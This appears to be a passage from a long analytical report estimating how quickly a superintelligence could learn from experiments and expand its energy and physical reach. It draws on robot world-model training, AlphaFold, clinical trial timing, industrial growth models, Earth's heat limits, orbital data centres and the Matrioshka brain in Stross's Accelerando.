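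In *InstructMove* (2026), training a robot on 200 simulated demonstrations worked at least as well as training it on 200 real ones. With simulated demonstrations, the robot reached the right object in 26 of 50 attempts instead of 19, and it lifted the object in 11 of 50 either way. Combining 2,000 simulated demonstrations with the 200 real ones gave the best results, with 34 reaches and 18 lifts. Other attempts to do without real demonstrations have gone less well. The system in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged 35% after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task.

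Davidson, writing for Forethought, says data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Coverage falls short when some skills or facts appear nowhere in the data. The robot results show that simulation can largely make up for having too little data. Gaps in coverage are harder to fill, because a simulator contains only what its engineers put in.

### Practice inside a learned world

A neural network can learn a simulator from recordings, including details that engineers would miss. This simulator, called a world model, takes a camera image and a planned movement and generates a video of what the camera would see next. A robot program can then practise inside the video.

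In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with a humanoid robot on three tasks, such as walking to a table and putting a bottle in a box. They first trained a program on simulated demonstrations and let it attempt each task on the real robot. They kept ten successes and ten failures per task and used them to adjust the world model to the real camera and room. The program then made 480 attempts at each task inside the world model, while another network evaluated its progress. On the real robot, average success rose from 23.3% to 75.0%. A program that learned directly from the same real attempts, without practice in the world model, reached 48.3%.

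So the 20 attempts yielded much more through the world model than through direct learning. The comparison program had only those 20 attempts, so the experiment does not show that imagined practice beats plentiful real practice. Chen and colleagues also tested every intermediate version on the real robot. If they used these tests to choose the final version, more than 20 real attempts went into the result.

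The imagined practice was not fast either. At up to a minute each, the 480 attempts add up to at most eight hours of experience. Generating the video took about nine hours on eight of the most expensive AI chips, so each chip produced experience at no more than about a ninth of the speed of real life. More chips or more efficient models would speed this up. For now, the main benefits of learned worlds are that the robot cannot fall over while practising and that it can learn more from a few recordings. The speed of AlphaZero's self-play is a poor guide to how quickly physical objects can be simulated.

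Several other groups have found similar improvements. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that feedback from a world model raised success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, and *WoVR* (2026) reports a gain of 22.3 percentage points for π0.5. The benefit was smaller in *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), which compared world models built by different groups. A robot that had to lift a bottle completed 10% of the steps before imagined practice and 25 to 30% after it.

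*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared attempts in these imagined worlds with real ones and found that tasks tended to be easier in the imagined version. *WoVR* warns of hallucination, in which a world model shows something that would not really happen, such as an object jumping into the robot's hand. An older training method gained 13.4 points on a precise robot arm but only 3.4 on a noisier one, and *WoVR* attributes the smaller gain to hallucination. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), filters checked whether each imagined attempt made progress on the task and whether the video matched the robot's movements. Only about 450 to 550 of 3,000 attempts passed in one round, and fewer passed in the next.

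Simulated practice also needs some success to build on. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that predicts touch as well as sight. Practice in this model raised the success rate of the robot control program π0.5 on real tasks from 59.1% to 70.8%. A weaker program never succeeded at handling a test tube or a Rubik's Cube, either before or after practice.

Most of these figures come from people testing their own methods, often with only 25 or 30 attempts per task. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, chance alone typically moves the result of 25 attempts by about ten percentage points. The improvement is too consistent to be only luck, but its size is uncertain.

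*WorldSample* (2026) added imagined experience to practice on a real robot and raised average success over five tasks from 56% to 82%. On two of these tasks, it needed 50% and 33% fewer real steps, which gives rough values for e of 2 and 1.5. A robot can also keep correcting its world model while it works. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), updating the model with new recordings helped a robot close a drawer in 95% of attempts. Such a robot learns partly at computer speed, but the recordings it occasionally needs to correct its model are still made in real time.

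### Why cars have taken longer

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of slow progress. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. They argue that driving software, much like AlphaZero, improved through repeated practice and correction, but took decades instead of hours because safety limited the speed of each round.

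The delay came despite extensive simulation. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, reported in 2021 that its software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation. In February 2026, it introduced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie that can generate events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

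Rare events explain much of the wait. If crashes happen at random with rate r per mile, a company that drives n miles without one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below r once:

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for fatal crashes. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, while ten thousand cars would take 46 days.

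Driving tests can therefore run in parallel very well. But it would be too dangerous to put ten thousand unproven cars on public roads at once, so companies start with a few and add more as evidence accumulates. A superintelligence could find more dangerous situations in simulation and judge safety sooner by tracking injuries, which are far more common than deaths. It would still have to persuade regulators to trust its simulator.

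Real roads also still reveal mistakes. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about twenty cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, some after the company had changed its software to prevent this. Waymo had to correct the software again across its whole fleet.

By early 2026, Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, according to its own figures, and Baidu had reported about 250,000 a week in China the previous autumn. Driverless taxis work, but they spread city by city. Transformer notes that a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, though after about sixteen years of moving around in the physical world.

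### AlphaFold and its fifty years of measurements

AlphaFold shows how much a machine can learn from past experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Scientists began collecting the results in the Protein Data Bank in 1971. By the time Google DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold, scientists had measured about 170,000 structures, usually estimated to cost around $100,000 each.

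In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted protein shapes that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and its predictions were about as accurate as many measurements. Two years later, a public database offered its predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times the number of measured structures it had learned from.

AlphaFold also used the variation produced by evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other across related species. Genome sequencing had recorded an enormous number of these patterns, mostly for other purposes. AlphaFold also learned partly from its own output, because its developers added its confident predictions for about 350,000 more sequences to the training data.

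AlphaFold therefore fits both Yudkowsky's view of unused data and Kelly's view of slow experiments. How often a superintelligence could repeat this success would depend on how many other fields already have such a stock of records. The Protein Data Bank is unusually large, uniform and reliable. Even with these records, AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape, and knowing a protein's correct shape is not enough to predict whether a drug will harm the liver.

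### Laboratories run by AI

An AI system can direct new experiments where the records are missing. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed reactions for making a protein outside living cells. An automated laboratory ran them and returned the measurements. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions, and the cost of making the protein fell to 40% below that of the best earlier recipe.

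If each reaction took four hours, running 36,000 of them one after another would take more than 16 years, while six rounds of parallel reactions would take a day. The rest of the project's time went on other work, such as preparing materials and analysing results, much of which robots might eventually speed up. But the system needed a lot of data, testing thousands of mixtures in each round. It also optimised only one protein, which chemists often choose because it glows and is easy to measure.

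A single experiment can sometimes yield more data as well. Laboratories that mix chemicals in a flowing stream usually wait for a reaction to finish before they measure it. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani and colleagues at North Carolina State University described an automated laboratory that kept changing the mixture and took a measurement every half second. Although the reactions ran no faster, it collected at least ten times as much data on quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays, as the older method did in the same time.

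Fast experiments are useful only if somebody interprets the results correctly. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials were new. The software had misread some of the X-ray patterns, and several of the reported materials were known compounds.

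It can also be hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the discovery relied on years of human laboratory work and provides little evidence of how well AI can manage without such work.

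Claude's contribution would still have some value in that case. Le Verrier relied on other people's observations of Uranus, and his calculation still saved astronomers a long search. To judge the enzyme case in the same way, we would need to know what the model had been given before it made its suggestion and how many experiments the suggestion saved. A claim of discovery is much more informative when the people making it publish everything the model was given.

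### What sets the length of a clinical trial

Many clinical trials end when enough events, such as infections or heart attacks, have occurred to compare a treatment with a placebo. Their length is roughly:

T = L + D / (N × λ)

D is the number of events needed, N is the number of patients and λ (lambda) is the event rate per patient. Doubling N halves the last term. L is the delay that extra patients cannot reduce, for example because the treatment takes months to work or its side effects appear late.

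The Covid vaccines show how small the avoidable part of the delay can become. Moderna and its partners finished designing their vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The final trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, began in late July, and the company applied for authorisation four months later. The two injections were four weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second. The trial would have taken about three months even if every volunteer had joined on the first day and infections had been plentiful, so money, volunteers and a widespread epidemic had already removed most of the avoidable delay.

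A superintelligence would have saved two days on designing the vaccine and perhaps a few weeks on the final trial. The six months between the two went to animal tests, smaller human trials and preparation. A superintelligence might have shortened these considerably, or designed the vaccine before the epidemic began.

For slow diseases, L is much longer, and the main hope is an early measurement that predicts the outcome. In the 1990s, researchers established that the amount of HIV in the blood predicts who will become ill, so later trials could judge a drug after months instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS. But early measurements can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on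 a placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

A reasoner with a better model of the heart might have foreseen this, but it would have needed the right data to build that model. Such a reasoner could also reduce the number of trials needed without shortening any of them. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, each new medicine would need half as many trials, an e of 2 for the field as a whole.

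In drug development, AI has mainly saved time before clinical trials begin. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find a target and a molecule for a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate drug after about 18 months. In 2025, it published promising results from a small trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. This was about six years after the project began, and larger trials were still to come. Biology accounted for only part of that time. Funding, recruitment and regulation took up much of the rest, and a society that organised them better could develop drugs faster without breaking any physical limit.

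### What supplied the feedback

These cases look less contradictory when one asks what told the learner whether it was right.

| Source of feedback | Cases | Speed of feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AlphaZero, ARC-AGI-3 | As fast as the computer runs | Covers only what follows from the rules |
| A simulator | MolmoBot, Zero-HLM; WEVO's imagined attempts | Can be very fast, but WEVO's video was slower than real time | Errors and omissions in the simulator |
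| Stored measurements | AlphaFold, and the recordings behind WEVO's world model | Fast once the data exist | Questions that nobody has measured |
| Fresh measurements | Driverless cars, automated laboratories, clinical trials | From half a second to decades | Cost, danger and waiting |

The time needed to get new measurements varies widely between fields. A chemist can see the result of a reaction within seconds, and an AI system with thousands of small reactors may spend longer thinking than waiting for results. The argument that slow experiments would hold back a superintelligence is much stronger for ageing than for materials science. A superintelligence would probably start in fields where experiments are short, which would make early progress look faster than progress as a whole.

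### An experiment that could separate the views

Researchers could test much of this now, with a few dozen secret tasks that use quick experiments. Some tasks might involve finding a recipe for producing an unfamiliar protein outside cells. In others, a robot would have to open a container with a mechanism nobody had built before. AI systems would receive everything published on the subject and 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 real trials. Some would also get ten or a hundred times as much computing power for simulated practice. Human experts would attempt the same tasks with the same numbers of trials.

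Dividing the number of trials the experts needed by the number the AI system needed would give a direct estimate of e. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether e was still rising.

The test should include pairs of identical systems, in which one system chooses its own trials and the other receives recordings of them. Both would have the same data, so any difference in what they understood would come from being able to act. The comparison would show how much is lost by only watching, though it would not settle whether new scientific concepts need a body.

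| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learning keeps the pace of the physical world | Without real trials, extra computing power hardly helps, and e stops rising from one generation to the next |
| New concepts need a body | Systems that choose their trials do much better than those that only watch |
| A little observation goes a long way | Three to ten trials are enough, and e keeps rising |
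| A society can build its own world | With enough computing power, systems do well without any real trials |

Quick tasks cannot show what would happen in medicine, where e may be quite different. AI systems could instead predict the results of large clinical trials already under way, with an independent body keeping the predictions sealed until the results came out. This would cost little, because the trials are happening anyway. If 60% of such trials succeed, the uncertainty about each result is 0.97 bits. A forecaster that was right 90% of the time, whichever way it predicted, would reduce this to about 0.47 bits, so existing data would already have contained about half the information needed to know the result. If new models improved on this year after year, doctors could safely make some trials smaller or skip them. If the forecasts stopped improving while the models got better at everything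 else, the remaining information would probably have to come from patients.

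## How fast could AI extend its energy supply and physical reach?

A society of superintelligences that wanted more computation or more experiments would have to build chips, laboratories and power stations. AI companies are already learning how long that takes. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 1.5% of the 32,402 terawatt-hours generated worldwide that year (Hindustan Times, *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, 2026). Demand from data centres grew by 17% in 2025, and from those built for AI by 50%.

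The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft plans a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin for 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

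Total electricity use is growing much more slowly. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and AI centres to triple their consumption. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA forecasts 1,000 terawatt-hours in its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* and says shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment kept it from forecasting more. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids can support.

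*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, puts the wait for transformers at two to three years and for gas turbines at five. Building a renewable power plant takes one to five years, and new transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some developers want to avoid the grid by generating their own power, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts they have proposed are under construction.

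Some of these waits have economic causes. A gas turbine takes less than five years to make, but customers wait that long because manufacturers are unsure how long the demand will last and are reluctant to build many new factories. A society that controlled its own factories would not have that worry, but it would still have to build new ones.

### Robots that build robots

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought ask how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work, including making more robots, factories and power plants. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with present technology the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Eventually, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves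 in days or weeks.

The estimate of how fast molecular machines could multiply relies partly on biology, since small organisms can multiply that fast. One reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, when nobody thinks a cheetah's speed is a limit for robots. The question is fair, but most animals have the advantage of eating complex molecules that other living things have already made, so a machine that had to start from rock might be slower.

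Another reader, David Manheim, thinks the estimate for human workers is too low. He says it assumes that ability follows a bell curve, whereas the best workers may be many times better than the average. That is plausible for programmers, but it matters less on a building site, where even the best builder has to wait for concrete to set.

The yearly doubling has better evidence because it can be checked against industrial accounts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it needs. He replaces human labour with robots and chips, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year.

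An economy with only one product shows how this works. Its growth rate is:

g = (1 − a)/k − d

Here a is the value of the parts, materials and energy used up in making a dollar's worth of output, k is the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce a dollar's worth a year, and d is the share of those machines and buildings that wears out each year. If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and d is 0.1, then g is 0.73 a year and output doubles every ln 2/0.73 years, or just under a year. Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because more factories would be of little use without more workers, who can't be manufactured.

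Binder finds that making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. If people consumed half the output, the economy would still double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because there are few robots today and few machines for making them. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. For comparison, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% this year, a rate that would double it in about 20 years.

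Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reaches a similar figure from different evidence. Demand shocks such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine made comparable industries grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. A shock of that size would let manufacturers double their output of established kinds of robot every 10 to 16 months. But they would rely on the existing economy's human workers and suppliers, so this is not evidence that robots could copy the whole economy at that speed.

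Binder's weakest assumption is that an AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot. He argues that jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. But one of the best robot programs trained in simulation opened a real door in only two of nine attempts. Binder accepts that current AI is not close to what his argument requires.

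### Minerals, building time and permission

Binder argues that ores could become much scarcer and more expensive without slowing growth much, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

This is a good answer for the first few doublings. If the cost of minerals rose tenfold, mining would still take up only about 9% of output, but a hundredfold rise would bring it to half. After ten doublings, the economy would use as much ore in a year as today's economy would use in a thousand years. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, points out that electronics already depend on increasingly scarce elements. With advanced enough technology, a society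 could recover them from waste and ordinary rock, but this would take so much energy that the shortage of minerals would become a shortage of energy.

Construction time is easier to calculate. Epoch AI reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or as little as six, and more than two years in most Western countries. Suppose that finished factories produce new ones at a rate b, and that each takes L years to complete. The factories opening today were begun L years ago, when industry was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so:

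g = b × e^(−gL)

The table uses the value of b that gives a doubling time of one year when there is no delay.

| Time to build each factory or power plant | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 9 months | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Even long delays therefore slow the growth without stopping it. Forethought's energy budget for Earth allows AI's electricity use to grow 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings. Those doublings would take 18 years with no delay and 56 years with a five-year delay. The IEA's forecast that AI data centres will triple their electricity use in five years implies a doubling time of 3.2 years, close to the one in the bottom row.

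Machines might also remain unable to do some work. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers.

Governments might forbid the growth. Binder expects them to slow it but doubts that they could stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Binder underestimates how much control a few governments would have at the start. A country can't begin without advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make. Governments can also restrict access to AI models, as the United States briefly did in 2026 when it put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Binder's argument would be much stronger once several countries had a complete robotic industry of their own.

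### The heat limit on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The physicist Tom Murphy popularised a simple calculation in 2011. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use rises about tenfold each century, since 1.023¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.7. It would match the absorbed sunlight after:

ln(120,000/20) / ln(1.023) ≈ 380 years

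A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For the Earth to radiate twice as much heat, its radiating temperature would have to rise by 19% (a factor of 2^(1/4)), or nearly 50°C.

Waste heat would become a problem much earlier. At 60 times today's energy use, it would equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 more watts per square metre and warms the planet by roughly 3°C, so this much waste heat would eventually warm it by nearly 2°C.

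| Growth in energy use | Time until waste heat adds nearly 2°C | Time until it equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% a year | 320 years | 670 years |
| 2.3% a year | 180 years | 380 years |
| Doubling every two years | 12 years | 25 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | 13 years |

Total energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to Income Magazine's *AIE* (2026). At that rate, demand would take centuries to reach the limit, but an industrial explosion would reach it within a couple of decades.

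The calculation assumes that all the energy is new to the Earth's surface, as fusion energy is. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 2.5 watts of heat for every watt of power it supplied. Pueyo notes that the same limit applies to solar power collected in space and sent to Earth.

Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have turned into heat anyway. Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on a panel that absorbs 900 and turns 200 into electricity. Over dark water, which absorbs slightly more than the panel, the panel adds no heat, even counting the heat from using the electricity. Pale desert sand might absorb only 650 watts, so a panel there adds 250 watts of heat for its 200 watts of electricity. That is half as much heat per watt of electricity as the fusion plant produces. But the amount of sunlight reaching the ground limits how much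 power solar panels there can produce.

### Data centres in orbit

A computer in space sends its heat away from the Earth and doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and in a suitable orbit it gets sunlight almost all the time. In May 2025, China launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites. That November, the start-up Starcloud launched into orbit an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and later trained a small language model on it. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month and planned to launch two test satellites in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

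Cooling computers in a vacuum is hard but manageable. As people often object, no air or water can carry the heat away, so the computers have to radiate it. A one-gigawatt data centre at 300 kelvins needs at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, half the area given earlier, because a flat panel radiates from both sides. Its solar cells take up more space, about three square kilometres.

Radiation damages chips as well. Google tested its own chips in a proton beam and found that the memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. Because the chips that train a large model must exchange data constantly, Google proposes flying 81 satellites in a cluster about two kilometres across. Broken parts that a technician on the ground could replace in minutes may be impossible to replace in orbit.

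The hardest problem is the mass that has to be launched. SpaceX's plans assume 100 kilowatts of computing for each tonne of satellite, so a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would mean launching a million tonnes a year. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes would have to fly 10,000 times, or more than once an hour. All the world's rockets put only a few thousand tonnes into orbit in 2025. Google thinks launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, a small fraction of the price of the chips on board. Cheaper launches would not ease the shortage of memory chips, because satellites need the same chips as data centres on the ground.

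### Taking Mercury apart

To get much more energy, a society would need material that is already in space. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how to dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They would use the power to mine material, launch it and make more collectors, which would power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

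They assumed that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, that half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors, and that each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit. Spread over a sphere as large as Mercury's orbit, the suitable half would have a mass of about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. The robots have to lift twice that, because the unsuitable half must be moved too, and this takes about 7 × 10⁷ joules. One square metre of collector supplies that much energy for lifting in less than three days.

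The five-year processing time therefore matters far more than the energy. During those five years, each collector supplies enough energy to launch the material for nearly 700 more. The swarm has to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶, which takes six rounds, or 30 years. If each round took 50 years, the project would take a little over 200. If factories could double only once a year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robots with present technology, it would take 55 doublings, or 55 years.

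Heat could delay the dismantling of Mercury much more. Removing most of the planet in four years would take about 190 megawatts of lifting power for every square metre of its surface. If just 1% of that ended up as heat in the ground, the surface would reach about 2,400 kelvins and melt, along with the mines. Keeping the surface at 700 kelvins, about the temperature of Mercury's hottest regions today, would extend the work from four years to more than 500. The robots could spread the rubble into a cloud with a much larger surface to radiate heat from, but designing around the heat would be a large part of the project.

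The scheme breaks no law of physics, and the finished swarm could power a Matrioshka brain. But building the swarm requires machines that can mine, refine, manufacture and repair themselves for decades without help, and nobody has built such machines on any scale. Genewein and colleagues list such swarms, usually called Dyson spheres, among the things a superintelligence might not be able to build.

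### What distance does to a fast society

A society spread around the Sun would have trouble communicating. Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross the diameter of Earth's orbit. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that delay as about 32 years, and would wait about 63 years for a reply.

| Signal path | Time | Time experienced at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
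| Across a 300-metre data centre | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| To the far side of the Earth, by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |
| From the Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Across the Earth's orbit | 1,000 seconds | 32 years |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

At this speed, members could no longer easily share what they learned. News from across the Earth's orbit would be a generation old when it arrived, and distant groups would develop separately. This might help with discovery, since groups that think differently make different mistakes, but the whole society could hardly work together on one problem.

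Members of an AI society could shorten the communication delays they experience by thinking more slowly. If they thought at a thousand times human speed, a signal crossing the Earth's orbit would seem to take about twelve days. They could instead stay close together, but then they would need to remove a great deal of heat from a small space. Capturing more energy increases a society's total computation, but it doesn't speed up a task in which each step has to wait for a distant member.

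### What greater reach lets a society observe

More power and matter also make new observations possible. Nobody knew that Pluto had flowing glaciers of frozen nitrogen until the New Horizons probe reached it in 2015, after a flight of nine and a half years. A very good reasoner might have listed such glaciers as a possibility, but someone had to send a probe to find out whether they existed.

Some experiments can produce results sooner if they are made larger. Many theories predict that protons eventually decay, though nobody has observed it. Physicists search by watching a large tank of water for years, and the expected number of decays is the number of protons multiplied by the time and divided by the average lifetime. The Japanese detector Super-Kamiokande monitors about 22,500 tonnes of water. If protons last 10³⁷ years on average, a decay would occur there about once every 1,300 years.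 In a detector a thousand times larger, one would occur about every 16 months.

Telescope arrays can distinguish finer detail when their dishes are farther apart, because the smallest detail they can resolve is proportional to the wavelength divided by that distance. In 2019, astronomers published the first picture of a black hole's shadow, taken with radio telescopes spread across the Earth. An array spread across the Earth's orbit could in principle see details more than 20,000 times finer. The 1,000-second delay that would divide a fast society would not limit such an array, because astronomers can record the signals and combine them later.

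Particle colliders show where greater reach stops helping. The energy of a proton in a ring is roughly:

E ≈ 0.3 × B × R

with E in billions of electronvolts, the magnetic field B in teslas and the bending radius R in metres. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which took 15 years from approval to first collisions, B is 8.3 and R is 2,800, so E is about 7,000. A ring around the equator with the same magnets would reach over 2,000 times that energy. But physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts. A ring for that energy would need a radius of 500 light years, and a proton would take more than 3,000 years to go round it once.

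Stronger magnets or a different kind of accelerator would shrink the ring, and better telescopes might find traces of such energies from the early universe. Kelly's claim that smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a collider is therefore too strong, since they might learn a great deal by working out what else to look at.

Travel time is the hardest of these delays to shorten. A probe moving at a fifth of the speed of light would need 21 years to reach the nearest star, and its first pictures would take another four years to reach Earth. No spacecraft has yet reached even a hundredth of that speed. A society that thought a million times faster than people would have the equivalent of 25 million years to predict what the pictures would show before they arrived.

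## What Accelerando and other fiction have taught people to expect

Novelists wrote about dismantling planets for computing power long before anyone asked a regulator for permission to put data centres in orbit. The best-known story of this kind, *Accelerando* by the British writer Charles Stross (2005), follows three generations of a family as the solar system around them becomes a computer. Stross had worked as a programmer during the dot-com boom, and a magazine first published the book as nine stories between 2001 and 2004.

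### From lobsters to computronium

In the first chapter of *Accelerando*, an inventor named Manfred Macx gets a phone call from software that wants to defect from Russia. It learned English by training a neural network on *Sesame Street* and *Teletubbies*. The callers turn out to be uploaded lobsters, copies of lobster brains that run on computers.

Manfred thinks matter that isn't computing is going to waste. In a speech that the comics writer Warren Ellis quotes on his website, he wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars, and he judges the solar system by its "MIPS per milligram", where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. Stross also measures history by processing power per unit of mass. In the novel, the solar system reaches an average of one MIPS per gram about ten years after machines start to add more processing power than newborn babies do. At that point, nobody can extrapolate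 progress any further.

Stross's numbers are loose. He gives each baby about two billion times as much computing power as the middle estimate for a brain used earlier in this report. The threshold is 2 × 10³⁶ instructions a second for all the planets together. If an instruction takes as much energy as one operation on a 2025 AI chip, reaching the threshold would require about a million times the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

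Later in the century, minds far beyond human level dismantle the planets and trade with one another under a system called Economics 2.0, in which ordinary people cannot compete. The survivors retreat to floating cities on Saturn. By the last chapter, *Survivor* (2005), they live in habitats between the stars because the solar system is off limits to them.

In Accelerando, a mind that fills a solar system seldom leaves it. It would need an enormous data link to send itself anywhere, and without one it would have to abandon most of itself. This is Stross's answer to the Fermi paradox, the question of why no aliens have visited us if they could have evolved in so many places in the galaxy.

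### Where the Matrioshka brain came from

The finished computer is a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells around a star that together use all of its energy output. Stross has Manfred's daughter Amber explain that the innermost shell is close to the melting point of iron, the outermost is as cold as liquid nitrogen, and each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

The idea passed from fiction to physics and back. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) described civilisations that surrounded their stars with light traps. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for the infrared glow of such structures, and he later credited Stapledon. In 1997, the American computer scientist Robert Bradbury was discussing planet-sized computers called "Jupiter brains" and began to work out an alternative.

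Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, announced the Matrioshka brain and its name to an internet mailing list, as an alternative to a solid computer as large as Jupiter. The solid computer would melt if it used all of a star's power, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. Thin shells avoid both problems. He estimated that a single shell might use 30% of the star's energy and a nested set 80 to 90%. The nested set would have 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion times the thinking capacity of humanity. He admitted choosing the name because an idea needs a catchy one to become popular.

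A manuscript from later that month, Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), bases the design on two extrapolations: engineers would have to build on the scale of a solar system and assemble materials atom by atom. The first of Stross's *Accelerando* stories appeared two years later, and the novel uses Bradbury's design and his name for it. A review on the website Fourmilab traces the rest of the plot mainly to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

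### Whether the shells would work

The nesting is sound physics, although it gains less than it seems to. A shell can use energy without using it up. Sunlight arrives from a surface at about 5,800 kelvins, the inner shell computes with it, and all of the energy then comes out again as heat at the shell's own temperature. The next shell can run on the difference between that temperature and its own. If radiation is treated as ordinary heat, a shell at temperature T₂ surrounding one at T₁ can turn at most a share 1 − T₂/T₁ of the power P into work. By Landauer's limit, that work erases at most this many bits a second:

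P(1 − T₂/T₁) / (kT₂ ln 2) = (P / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

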